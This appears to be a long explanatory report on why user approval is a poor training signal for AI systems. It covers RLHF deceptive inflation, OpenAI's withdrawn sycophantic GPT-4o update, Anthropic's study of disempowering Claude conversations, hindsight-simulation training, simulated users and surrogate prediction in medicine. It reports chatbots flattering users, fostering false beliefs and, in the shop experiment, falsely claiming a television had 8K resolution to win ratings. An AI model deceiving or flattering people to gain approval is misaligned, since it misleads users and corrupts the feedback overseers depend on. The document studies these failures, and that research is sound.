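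Lang and colleagues considered a system trained with RLHF that looks as good as possible to the rater but isn't really the best. They proved that, compared with a truly best system that looks worse, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, not on chance.

The type of failure to expect depends on how much the rater trusts the system. If Dana thinks the chance that the cheap room is noisy is p, she expects to gain 60 − 70p dollars from it. This is more than the $20 from the honest booking as long as p is below about 57%, so an assistant that doesn't mention the noise gets the better rating unless she is very suspicious. But a very suspicious traveller might also doubt that the $130 room is quiet, and an assistant could then get a better rating by paying extra for a hotel with a certificate to prove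 it.

Lang and colleagues show that if a rater knew exactly how a system behaves and reasoned perfectly about its results, the system would, on average, look as good to that rater as it actually was. But someone who uses an assistant to book three hotels a year will never know its behavior that well.

Developers could instead try to correct for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the software example where ordinary RLHF had failed, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. The corrected method found the best action in three of the four, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the ratings fit more than one account of what the rater wanted, and more data of the same kind would not have shown which was right. With real users, developers would also have to estimate the users' beliefs.

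### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

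For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This account is plausible, but it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

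Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. But the A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Since OpenAI had trained the model to earn good thumbs ratings, good ratings in the test were weak evidence that it had improved. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

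OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

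### How users rated conversations that led them astray

OpenAI noticed the problem in days because the change was sudden and affected many people. Approval may also favour replies that cause trouble for only a few users, which is much harder to notice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They searched for three risks: that users would end up with false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to Claude, or let it make personal decisions or write personal messages for them. A Claude model classified the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones, to protect users' privacy.

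Severe risks were rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. The most common of the three, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three risks, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe received a thumbs-up more often than average.

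The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In about 50 cases, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and appeared to have acted on them, for example by cancelling subscriptions, sending confrontational messages or ending relationships. Most still held the beliefs. In about 50 others, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

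Across the rated sample, conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs were again rated above average, while those in which users had taken actions that didn't reflect their values were rated much lower. We would expect this if people rate based on what they currently believe, since someone who has accepted a false story has no reason to complain about it. However, the low ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the classifier often flagged an action as harmful when the user expressed regret, which made it more likely to select unhappy users.

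This evidence doesn't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. A reply in a risky conversation can also correctly predict what the person would want if informed. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message to their sister may still want that exact message after learning every relevant fact. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect a real desire to defer.

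They also checked whether a reward model at Anthropic showed the same tendency as the users. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. Selecting the reply that the reward model scored highest hardly changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, neither strongly encouraged the behaviour nor discouraged it.

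### Who presses the button

Most users never rate anything, and those who do may not be representative. Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant, and 800 are pleased with it and 200 are annoyed. If 2% of the pleased users and 10% of the annoyed users rate it, the company gets 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Only 44% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of users are pleased.

Now suppose the company gives the assistant a warmer tone. The assistant still pleases only the same 800 people, but 5% of them now respond. The company gets 40 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, so its approval rate rises to 67%.

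Changes in who responds can also distort trends. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common among rated conversations during 2025, but they couldn't tell why. Users might have started to confide in Claude more. Or, as models made fewer basic mistakes, users may have submitted fewer complaints about them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated.

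The people an assistant has harmed most may be missing from the approval ratings. Someone who follows bad advice and regrets it a week later would have to find the old conversation to change the rating, and hardly anyone is likely to do that. A company can reduce these problems by asking randomly chosen users directly, although some will still not answer.

### Weeks later

Researchers can pay trial participants to come back, so they get answers from nearly everyone. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later.

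By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, who had discussed hobbies. But those who had discussed a problem were no better off than the control group on a combined measure of well-being, and right after the conversation they had been slightly worse off.

A company that surveyed only its own users would have seen much more positive results. When asked on a five-point scale whether advice about a problem had made them feel better, people who had followed it answered about one point higher than people who hadn't. The difference was just as large for advice about hobbies. Perhaps following almost any advice helps, or perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better anyway.

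One conversation may be too little to change someone's well-being, and the trial had no group without a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, on topics chosen so that uncritical agreement could do some harm.

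People consistently rated the sycophantic version as more helpful than the neutral one. Yet its users were less satisfied with their social lives away from the chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), and their emotional well-being was no different. The difference in social satisfaction is small and came from an exploratory part of the study, so it needs repeating. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

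First impressions can also fade. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Meta's Llama model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek a personal relationship with the user or avoid one. People found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale at the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. The researchers found no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health from the month of use.

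People did not, however, find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the distant ones, and this hardly changed over the month. So asking "Was this helpful?" instead of "Did you enjoy this?" seems to reduce the effect of a friendly manner on ratings. But asking about helpfulness didn't protect against sycophancy in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, probably because someone whose plan has just been praised has a reason to think the conversation was useful.

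Ratings also depend on how long people have used a system. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. How useful and competent they found the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. Testers comparing a new assistant with a familiar one should therefore use ratings from the same stage of use.

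These trials show that approval is a poor guide to whether people end up better off. They didn't test whether the chatbots had predicted anyone's informed preference.

### Asking about the past six months

A company can also ask users, months later, whether its product has made their lives better. In autumn 2025, OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set an unusual standard for the app: looking back over six months, most users should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without it. If not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and it would discontinue the service if it couldn't fix the problem.

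This is a more demanding test than a thumbs-up, because a video that is fun for ten seconds may not seem worth the time six months later. But users would have to compare their lives with how they would have gone without the app. People who disliked the app and left after a week might not count as users. And a majority could be satisfied even if the app made life much worse for a large minority.

The six-month answer also comes far too late to decide which video to show next. OpenAI said at launch that it had built in ways to poll users periodically on their well-being and offer them changes to their feed. The feed favoured videos likely to inspire people to make their own. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) describes the aim as encouraging creativity and active participation over passive scrolling. That may well be better for people than maximising watch time, but it is another proxy,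 and someone would have to check it against the later answers.

Sora didn't last long enough to show whether this could work. On March 24, 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to close the app. Reece (2026) noted on a personal blog that the news came almost exactly six months after Altman had set the standard. The app and website closed on April 26, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios reported that OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora used a lot of scarce computing power, so the closure isn't evidence that users felt either better or worse off.

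A company could get a more reliable answer by giving a random group of applicants access first and making the others wait. Six months later, it would ask everyone in both groups, including people who had stopped using the app, the same questions about their lives. It could then compare the two groups' answers instead of asking users to imagine life without the app.

### Where immediate approval works

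A thumbs-up costs almost nothing to collect and arrives within seconds, while the alternatives are all slow and expensive. A company with millions of users can learn in an afternoon that a new version is annoying people. Even after withdrawing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI described the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Approval is also a sound measure when users can judge the result on sight. If Dana asks for a confirmation in French and gets one in German, or sees that the assistant has booked the wrong weekend, she can tell it made a mistake without waiting for the consequences. Lang and colleagues start from an earlier mathematical result that supports this. If raters see everything that matters, and choose the better of two attempts more reliably when the difference in quality is larger, one can work out which behaviour is best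 from enough comparisons.

Testers can sometimes get a more informed rating by changing what the user sees before rating a booking. For a random sample of bookings, the confirmation page could show both rooms, their prices and a plain sentence about the builders. Dana's rating would then be much closer to an informed judgement, though she would still have to guess how well she would sleep.

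## Training and testing with simulated outcomes

A confirmation page can tell Dana about the builders before she rates her booking, but she still has to imagine the night. With simulated hindsight, a language model first describes the night for her, with drilling that starts at eleven, earplugs that help a little, and about three hours' sleep. This is much quicker than waiting for real stays, and it works even for rooms nobody stayed in.

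Models can also play the traveller, asking the assistant questions and reacting to its answers, so developers can test the assistant without recruiting anyone. In both cases a prediction replaces the missing observation, and someone has to check how good the prediction is.

### Rating the outcome instead of the promise

Liang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, used simulated hindsight to train chatbots. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), has five steps:

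1. A real or simulated user consults a chatbot.
2. The user acts on the conversation, for example by buying something or leaving the shop.
3. A world model, which is a model that predicts what will happen next, generates the outcome of that action.
4. A rater who has seen both the conversation and the outcome gives a rating, or picks the better of two conversations.
5. The developer trains the chatbot towards the conversations that did well.

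Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step, so the rater has to guess the outcome. Two formulas show why this matters. Let s be the facts of the world, such as whether the builders will work tonight, and let z be Dana's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is how well things should go for her on average if the facts are s and she acts on z, with later results counting somewhat less than earlier ones. Then

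foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

where E is an average over the possible facts, weighted by their probabilities. In the foresight value, the probabilities are b, Dana's own beliefs after the conversation. In the hindsight value, they are P, the world model's beliefs given its information, w. The assistant can change b by talking to Dana. It can't change P if w excludes the conversation, which a developer can ensure by keeping the dialogue out of the world model's prompt.

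In the earlier example, Dana expected to gain $53 from the $90 room if the assistant didn't mention the builders, and $60 if it called the street peaceful. Suppose the world model has access to the guest reviews and estimates a 95% chance of drilling. The hindsight value of the $90 room is then −$6.50 whatever the assistant said about the street, while the $130 room is still worth $20. The assistant can still persuade Dana to book the $90 room, but its rating will depend on how that room turns out.

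Keeping the outcome independent of the conversation removes the reward for overselling even when the world model is inaccurate, though it doesn't correct the model's errors. If the model wrongly put the chance of drilling at 50%, the cheap room's value would come out at $25, and training would favour the wrong booking. But the value would be $25 whether or not the assistant claimed the street was peaceful, so the assistant would gain nothing by making the claim.

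Liang and colleagues also proved that raters' comparisons improve as they see further ahead. For example, suppose each day counts 90% as much as the day before, and a day's result can vary by at most one unit. What happens after day N can then change a comparison by at most 0.9^(N+1) / (1 − 0.9) units. This limit is 9 units if the rater sees only day 0, but about 0.4 if the rater sees through day 30. The proof doesn't cover errors in the simulated events that the rater does see.

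### A shop with hidden features

The main experiment took place in a simulated shop with ten kinds of product. Each customer chose between three products of the same kind, or bought nothing. Every product had a price and a description, which listed each of eight features as present or absent, or didn't mention it. The chatbot could see all of this, but the customer couldn't see the features and sometimes couldn't see the prices. Each customer had an absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television.

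The customer scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a product that met the requirement, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

In one case, televisions A and C both had 8K resolution, but A cost $1,860 and C cost $1,438. Television B cost $1,010, and its description didn't list a resolution. Buying C scored 1, buying A scored 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77, and buying B scored −1. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

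Liang and colleagues tried two amounts of hindsight. With partial hindsight, the customer gets limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchased product meets the requirement. With oracle hindsight, the customer gets full information, including what the other products would have offered. Dana would know how she slept in her own room if she had partial hindsight, and with oracle hindsight she would also know about the room she turned down.

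The researchers trained small versions of Llama, Meta's language model, while a larger version played the customer, the rater and the world model. Training used 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. In one set of runs, training on immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. Training with partial hindsight instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18.

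Those runs used proximal policy optimization, in which the chatbot keeps producing new replies and a reward model scores them. Liang and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. With immediate ratings, this method gave a utility of −0.51, which is still bad but better than in the earlier runs. The difference suggests that more opportunity to optimize for a faulty score does more damage.

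The same pattern appeared when the chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses. Training in the shop also affected results on TrustLLM, a set of tests for honesty and other kinds of trustworthiness. Average accuracy on questions about made-up information was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

Partial hindsight can miss a better option that the customer never learns about. Liang and colleagues give the example of a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Both the $950 and the $770 models had them, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model and called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it and could later confirm that the racks were adjustable, so they saw no reason to complain. The utility was only 0.81 because the customer had paid $180 too much. Felt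 regret also misses such hidden alternatives, but oracle hindsight would have revealed the cheaper model.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two of their trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a requirement and a list of products with hidden features, and could ask about the feature and the price. The researchers had generated the chatbots' replies in advance. Participants chose a product or left, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

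| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) | Chatbot trained with partial hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. But users of the first one did worse on average than if they had all bought nothing, which would have scored 0.

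With the hindsight-trained chatbot, people who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to have higher utility. With the other chatbot, the two were not significantly correlated. Immediate ratings may therefore still be a useful measure, as long as the chatbot wasn't trained to maximise them.

### How far the result reaches

The researchers could calculate utility because they had told participants what to want. This makes the comparison unusually clear, since nobody can dispute that a customer who must have 8K resolution was wrong to buy a television without it. But the chatbot only had to report the features honestly to someone who had already said which one mattered, so it didn't have to predict a preference. In Dana's case, this would be like telling the assistant that the room must be quiet. The study can't show whether an assistant would correctly predict that she would pay $40 to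 avoid the noise.

The assigned requirement also makes the second rating less surprising, because someone who learns that a product fails an absolute requirement is almost bound to be disappointed. Nobody had to live with the television, so the study also avoided most of the ways real outcomes distort later judgements, such as when a lovely breakfast follows a terrible night.

Only buyers learned anything new. If a chatbot wrongly convinced someone that nothing in the shop was suitable, that person left with a utility of 0 instead of a possible 1, but had no reason to lower the second rating. A chatbot trained on such ratings might learn that discouraging a purchase is safer than recommending one. To prevent this, a developer could show non-buyers what they would have got from the best product.

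The training used a language model's judgements, so Liang and colleagues checked them against people's. In ten scenarios, 30 participants each dealt with two shops' chatbots and said which shop they preferred. The model agreed with the majority every time, and its actions, such as buying or leaving, matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are very few, since a model that agreed with the majority in only three-quarters of all scenarios would still have about a 6% chance of matching all ten. Agreement with the majority also counts the same whether the vote was 16 to 14 or unanimous, so the check gives little evidence about whether the model can stand in for a particular person.

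### When the world model makes the same mistake

The argument for RLHS is that the assistant doesn't control the simulated outcomes, so it can't gain by distorting them. But if the world model and the assistant learned from similar text, they may make the same mistakes. Suppose guests describe the street outside the $90 hotel as "lively" and neither model infers that they mean drilling. The assistant doesn't warn Dana, the world model simulates a peaceful night for her, and the rater approves. The prediction is wrong even though nobody oversold the hotel.

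Training can also make such a mistake more harmful. If the world model overrates a certain kind of hotel, the assistant earns good ratings by sending people there. It can do this without lying about the hotels, because the simulated stays are more pleasant than real ones would be.

Liang and colleagues also tested a world model based on the same small model as the assistant. It simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger world model, but utility was still positive, at 0.12 compared with 0.18 for the larger one. This supports their claim that an imperfect world model can help. It is weaker evidence about blind spots that the assistant and world model share, because the outcome in the shop depends on a table of features, and whether a television has 8K resolution is much easier to get right than how well a stranger will sleep.

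A developer could look for shared mistakes by simulating a few hundred stays before they happen and comparing the simulations with what guests report afterwards. The sample should include plenty of hotels that the assistant has learned to recommend, because a world model might be accurate on average but wrong about exactly those hotels.

A rater who sees a single simulated journey with a missed connection may blame the assistant for bad luck. It would probably be better to run many simulations and tell the rater, for example, that 33 of 100 passengers missed the connection.

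### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

Developers can also simulate the rest of a conversation instead of its consequences in the world. This helps because a good reply may look unhelpful at first. For example, asking Dana whether noise bothers her delays her booking, so that message, rated alone, would probably score lower than a reply that booked a room immediately. Asking can score higher if the rating includes the next few messages, because Dana answers the question and gets a better room.

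Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model this way. For each possible reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation. The reply's score is the average over these simulated continuations of

task success − length penalty + interactivity

Task success measures how close the final result is to a reference, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. The length penalty discourages conversations that take a long time to read. Another model scores how engaging the conversation was. Looking further ahead, up to three turns, generally improved the results.

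In simulated tests, the new model performed tasks 18.5% better on average than the best baseline. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the new model, and people spent 10.4% less time. Zhang, Knox and Choi had used simulated future turns in 2024 specifically to teach models to ask clarifying questions.

These methods reward an assistant for discovering what the user already wants. The simulated user in *CollabLLM* has a fixed goal from the start, even if the first message describes it badly. Asking Dana about noise would work if she already knows she hates it, but less well if she has never thought about drilling at night and would form an opinion only after hearing about it.

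The gains also depend on how the simulated user is made. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. When the simulated user was a language model simply told to act like a user, training made no detectable difference, with people preferring the trained assistant to the original 50.6% of the time. When the simulated user was a model further trained on messages from real users, people preferred the resulting assistant 58.1% of the time.

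The first assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with the simulated user it had trained with. With the more realistic simulated user, it scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained on realistic messages scored 82.5. The first assistant had apparently adapted to an unusually easy simulated user. Using a larger model to play the user didn't significantly help, but using a larger model trained on real messages did.

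*CollabLLM* also used a role-playing model and found a benefit with real people. The two studies used different models and scoring methods, so both results may be right. But a good score with the simulated user from training is not enough to predict how people will respond.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a model trained on conversations with simulated patients. Its advantage over the untrained version persisted when psychiatrists played the patients and graded the transcripts. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the improvement in every clinical category, but not its size. It also couldn't predict which model would do better in a given case, which would matter a great deal to an individual patient. Psychiatrists playing patients know which symptoms are important, so real patients may be harder for the model.

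### Learning from what users write next

Many reactions don't need to be simulated because real conversations already contain them. If Dana answers a recommendation with "I said under $100", her reply shows that the assistant made a mistake, even if she doesn't press a thumbs-down button.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turned these follow-up messages into training data. A language model writes a reply in small pieces called tokens, giving each possible token a probability. After the user responds, the method shows the same model the original request together with the user's later message, and recalculates the probability of each token in the old reply. The training signal for a token is

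log(probability with the follow-up) − log(probability without it)

Training makes a token less likely if this number is negative and more likely if it is positive. For example, suppose a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. When the model is shown that complaint, it gives the extra words a lower probability, so training teaches it to leave them out.

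The researchers applied this method to 14,000 conversations between real users and older chatbots. One model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and it followed instructions slightly better. A smaller model's win rate rose more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but it got a little worse at difficult mathematics and coding problems. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a related approach that also draws on users' earlier conversations, and reports clear improvements when results are measured for each user.

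Follow-up messages from real users avoid the errors of a simulated user, but users usually send them before they see the consequences. Dana will write back at once if the price is wrong. If she doesn't know about the builders, she may write "Perfect, thanks!", and training on that message would reinforce the assistant's failure to mention them. Her complaint at one in the morning would be much more useful, but it would be available only if she sent it in the same conversation.

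Many users don't write back. Kleine Buening and colleagues started with about 20,000 conversations and had to drop about 6,000 because they contained only one request and one reply. Some of those users probably got what they wanted, while others gave up.

### Simulated users who have something to learn

Simulated users can test an assistant as well as train it. Most such tests give the simulated user a complete set of preferences and check whether the assistant asks about them. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argued that this is unrealistic because shoppers often don't know enough to answer. Someone buying a first pair of hiking boots can give a price and a size but may have no view on how deep the grooves in the sole should be.

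CoShop, a test released in June 2026, sorts product features into three kinds. A simulated shopper can state a preference about some features as soon as the assistant asks. Others require an example, because the shopper must first see an actual product. The rest require an explanation, such as how two fabrics differ. The assistant has up to five turns to talk to the shopper, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences formed during the conversation. The choice counts as correct if it is the target item, the last thing a real person in the data bought or rated highly.

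| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

None of the five models scored above 56% in any category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received every preference at the start, compared with 27.6% in CoShop, so searching wasn't the main problem. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when it could learn every preference just by asking, compared with 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations.

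The models' messages contained plenty of questions but almost no explanations of technical features. The models often showed products without the details that would have helped the shopper form a new preference. GPT-5.2 also tended to stop the conversation early and search on its own, before establishing what the shopper would want. When Saracay and colleagues replaced the models' product descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1-mini's average accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. All five models now have stronger successors, so these scores apply to assistants from early 2026, not the best current ones.

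The low scores don't mean that the other recommendations were bad, because the person who bought one shirt might have been just as happy with another that the test counts as wrong. The purchase may also have been a mistake, since the data for clothes show what someone bought but not whether they liked it. CoShop treats the purchase, a revealed preference, as the informed preference the shopper would have after learning about every feature.

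CoShop also makes an assumption about what the simulated shopper knows. If the real person bought black clothes much more often than the catalogue would suggest, CoShop assumes they could say they like black. To check the basic idea, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Everyone wanted an example or an explanation for at least one feature. People could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study didn't test whether these preferences would last or affect what people bought. The question may have created some of them, as happens with constructed preferences.

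*AcCoRD* (2026), released two months later, comes closer to Dana's situation. Some of its simulated users have "triggered" preferences, which they reveal only if the assistant mentions a particular fact. For example, a shopper may discover that she wants running shoes with a carbon-fibre plate when the assistant describes a pair that has one. Asking her generally what else matters to her doesn't reveal this preference.

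In the shopping tasks, models scored between 0.71 and 0.84 out of 1 on firm preferences that the user had but hadn't mentioned, and between 0.09 and 0.30 on triggered preferences. Telling the models to think about what they didn't know made no consistent difference. The strongest models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, are now old.

A test of this kind could include a traveller who objects to noise only after hearing about the builders. But someone has to decide which simulated travellers will object. For the travel tasks in *AcCoRD*, a language model wrote the triggered preferences, so an assistant scores well by mentioning facts that another model predicted would matter. A simulated Dana who switches to the $130 room is a model's prediction of what Dana would choose if informed. If the assistant predicts the same choice, then the two models agree, but this is weaker evidence that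 the prediction is right than one real traveller switching rooms.

### How closely simulated users match real ones

Researchers have started to measure the difference by giving people and models the same tasks. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers who needed an AI agent's help with an airline booking or an online order, and gave the same 165 tasks to 31 simulated users.

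The simulated customers were generally easier to deal with. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and were less likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

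Simulated users were also poor substitutes for people as raters. GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the service were higher than people's by 18% of the scale. An assistant trained on such ratings would receive ratings that were too high even when the simulated user understood the outcome.

Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task results and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulated user scored 76.0, while different groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Four models trained to resemble people also did badly, perhaps because they struggled to follow the detailed instructions for each task. Suh and colleagues, however, found that training on real messages made a simulated user more useful. Their conversations were more open-ended, so the best simulated user may depend on the task.

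Changing the simulated user can also change an assistant's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same shopping agent and varied only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a difference a developer could easily mistake for an improvement in the agent.

They also compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On a smaller set of tasks, the agent's success rate with simulated customers differed from its rate with Americans by an average of 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with 39.0% of Americans. On tasks where it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of Americans. Part of the difference on the tasks it had always failed may be chance, because each task had only five simulated runs,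 and an agent that succeeds 30% of the time will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time.

The simulation was also less accurate for some groups. The gap was 11.7 points for white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. A company that tested only with simulated customers could therefore release an assistant that works much worse for some users than the company expects.

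Better descriptions of individual users can reduce the problem. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users often fill gaps in a description with generic behaviour. Its method generates a description of a user from a real conversation, simulates the conversation, and uses the differences between the two conversations to improve the description. The average score for similarity to the real user rose from 3.41 to 4.93 out of 10 after one round, and to 6.10 after ten. A language model gave these scores, although the researchers checked its judgements against people's preferences.

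These studies measure whether simulated users write, complete tasks and give ratings as people do. But an assistant that has to predict informed preferences needs simulated users who change their minds when the real people would, as a traveller might about a room. The studies of digital twins give reason for caution, because even hundreds of a person's answers produced only weak predictions of that person's other answers.

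A developer could test this directly by building a simulated version of each of 500 travellers from their past bookings. The real travellers and their simulated versions would read the same sentence about the builders and choose a room. The developer would then compare each traveller's choice with their simulated version's, because the totals could match even if the simulated Dana chose a different room from the real Dana.

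## Scoring a predictor when every proxy has errors

When patients can't speak for themselves, doctors in most American states turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who has to choose what the patient would have chosen. The surrogate's task is much like the assistant's with Dana, because the patient can't hear the facts and decide. Medical researchers have been scoring these predictions since at least the 1990s, and their results show that a poor predictor can still get a respectable percentage right.

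### How well relatives predict

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarised their 2006 review of 16 studies and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, such as after a stroke that had left them in a coma for months, and their surrogates separately tried to predict the answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin.

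It isn't clear that talking about treatment beforehand helps surrogates predict what patients want. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit, and *I Wish I Knew* describes similar findings among couples. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate.

Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a rule based on what most Americans want, which ignored who the patient was. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios where the rule could be compared with surrogates, it was right 78.5% of the time and they were right 78.4% of the time.

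A high score is also weak evidence of skill when almost everyone gives the same answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates in 200 pairs predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 192 (96%) were right. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have scored 97.5%. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

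### Patient preference predictors

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted to survey many people about their backgrounds, values and wishes in various medical situations. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would want.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. The best of its three versions was right 70.6% of the time, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners.

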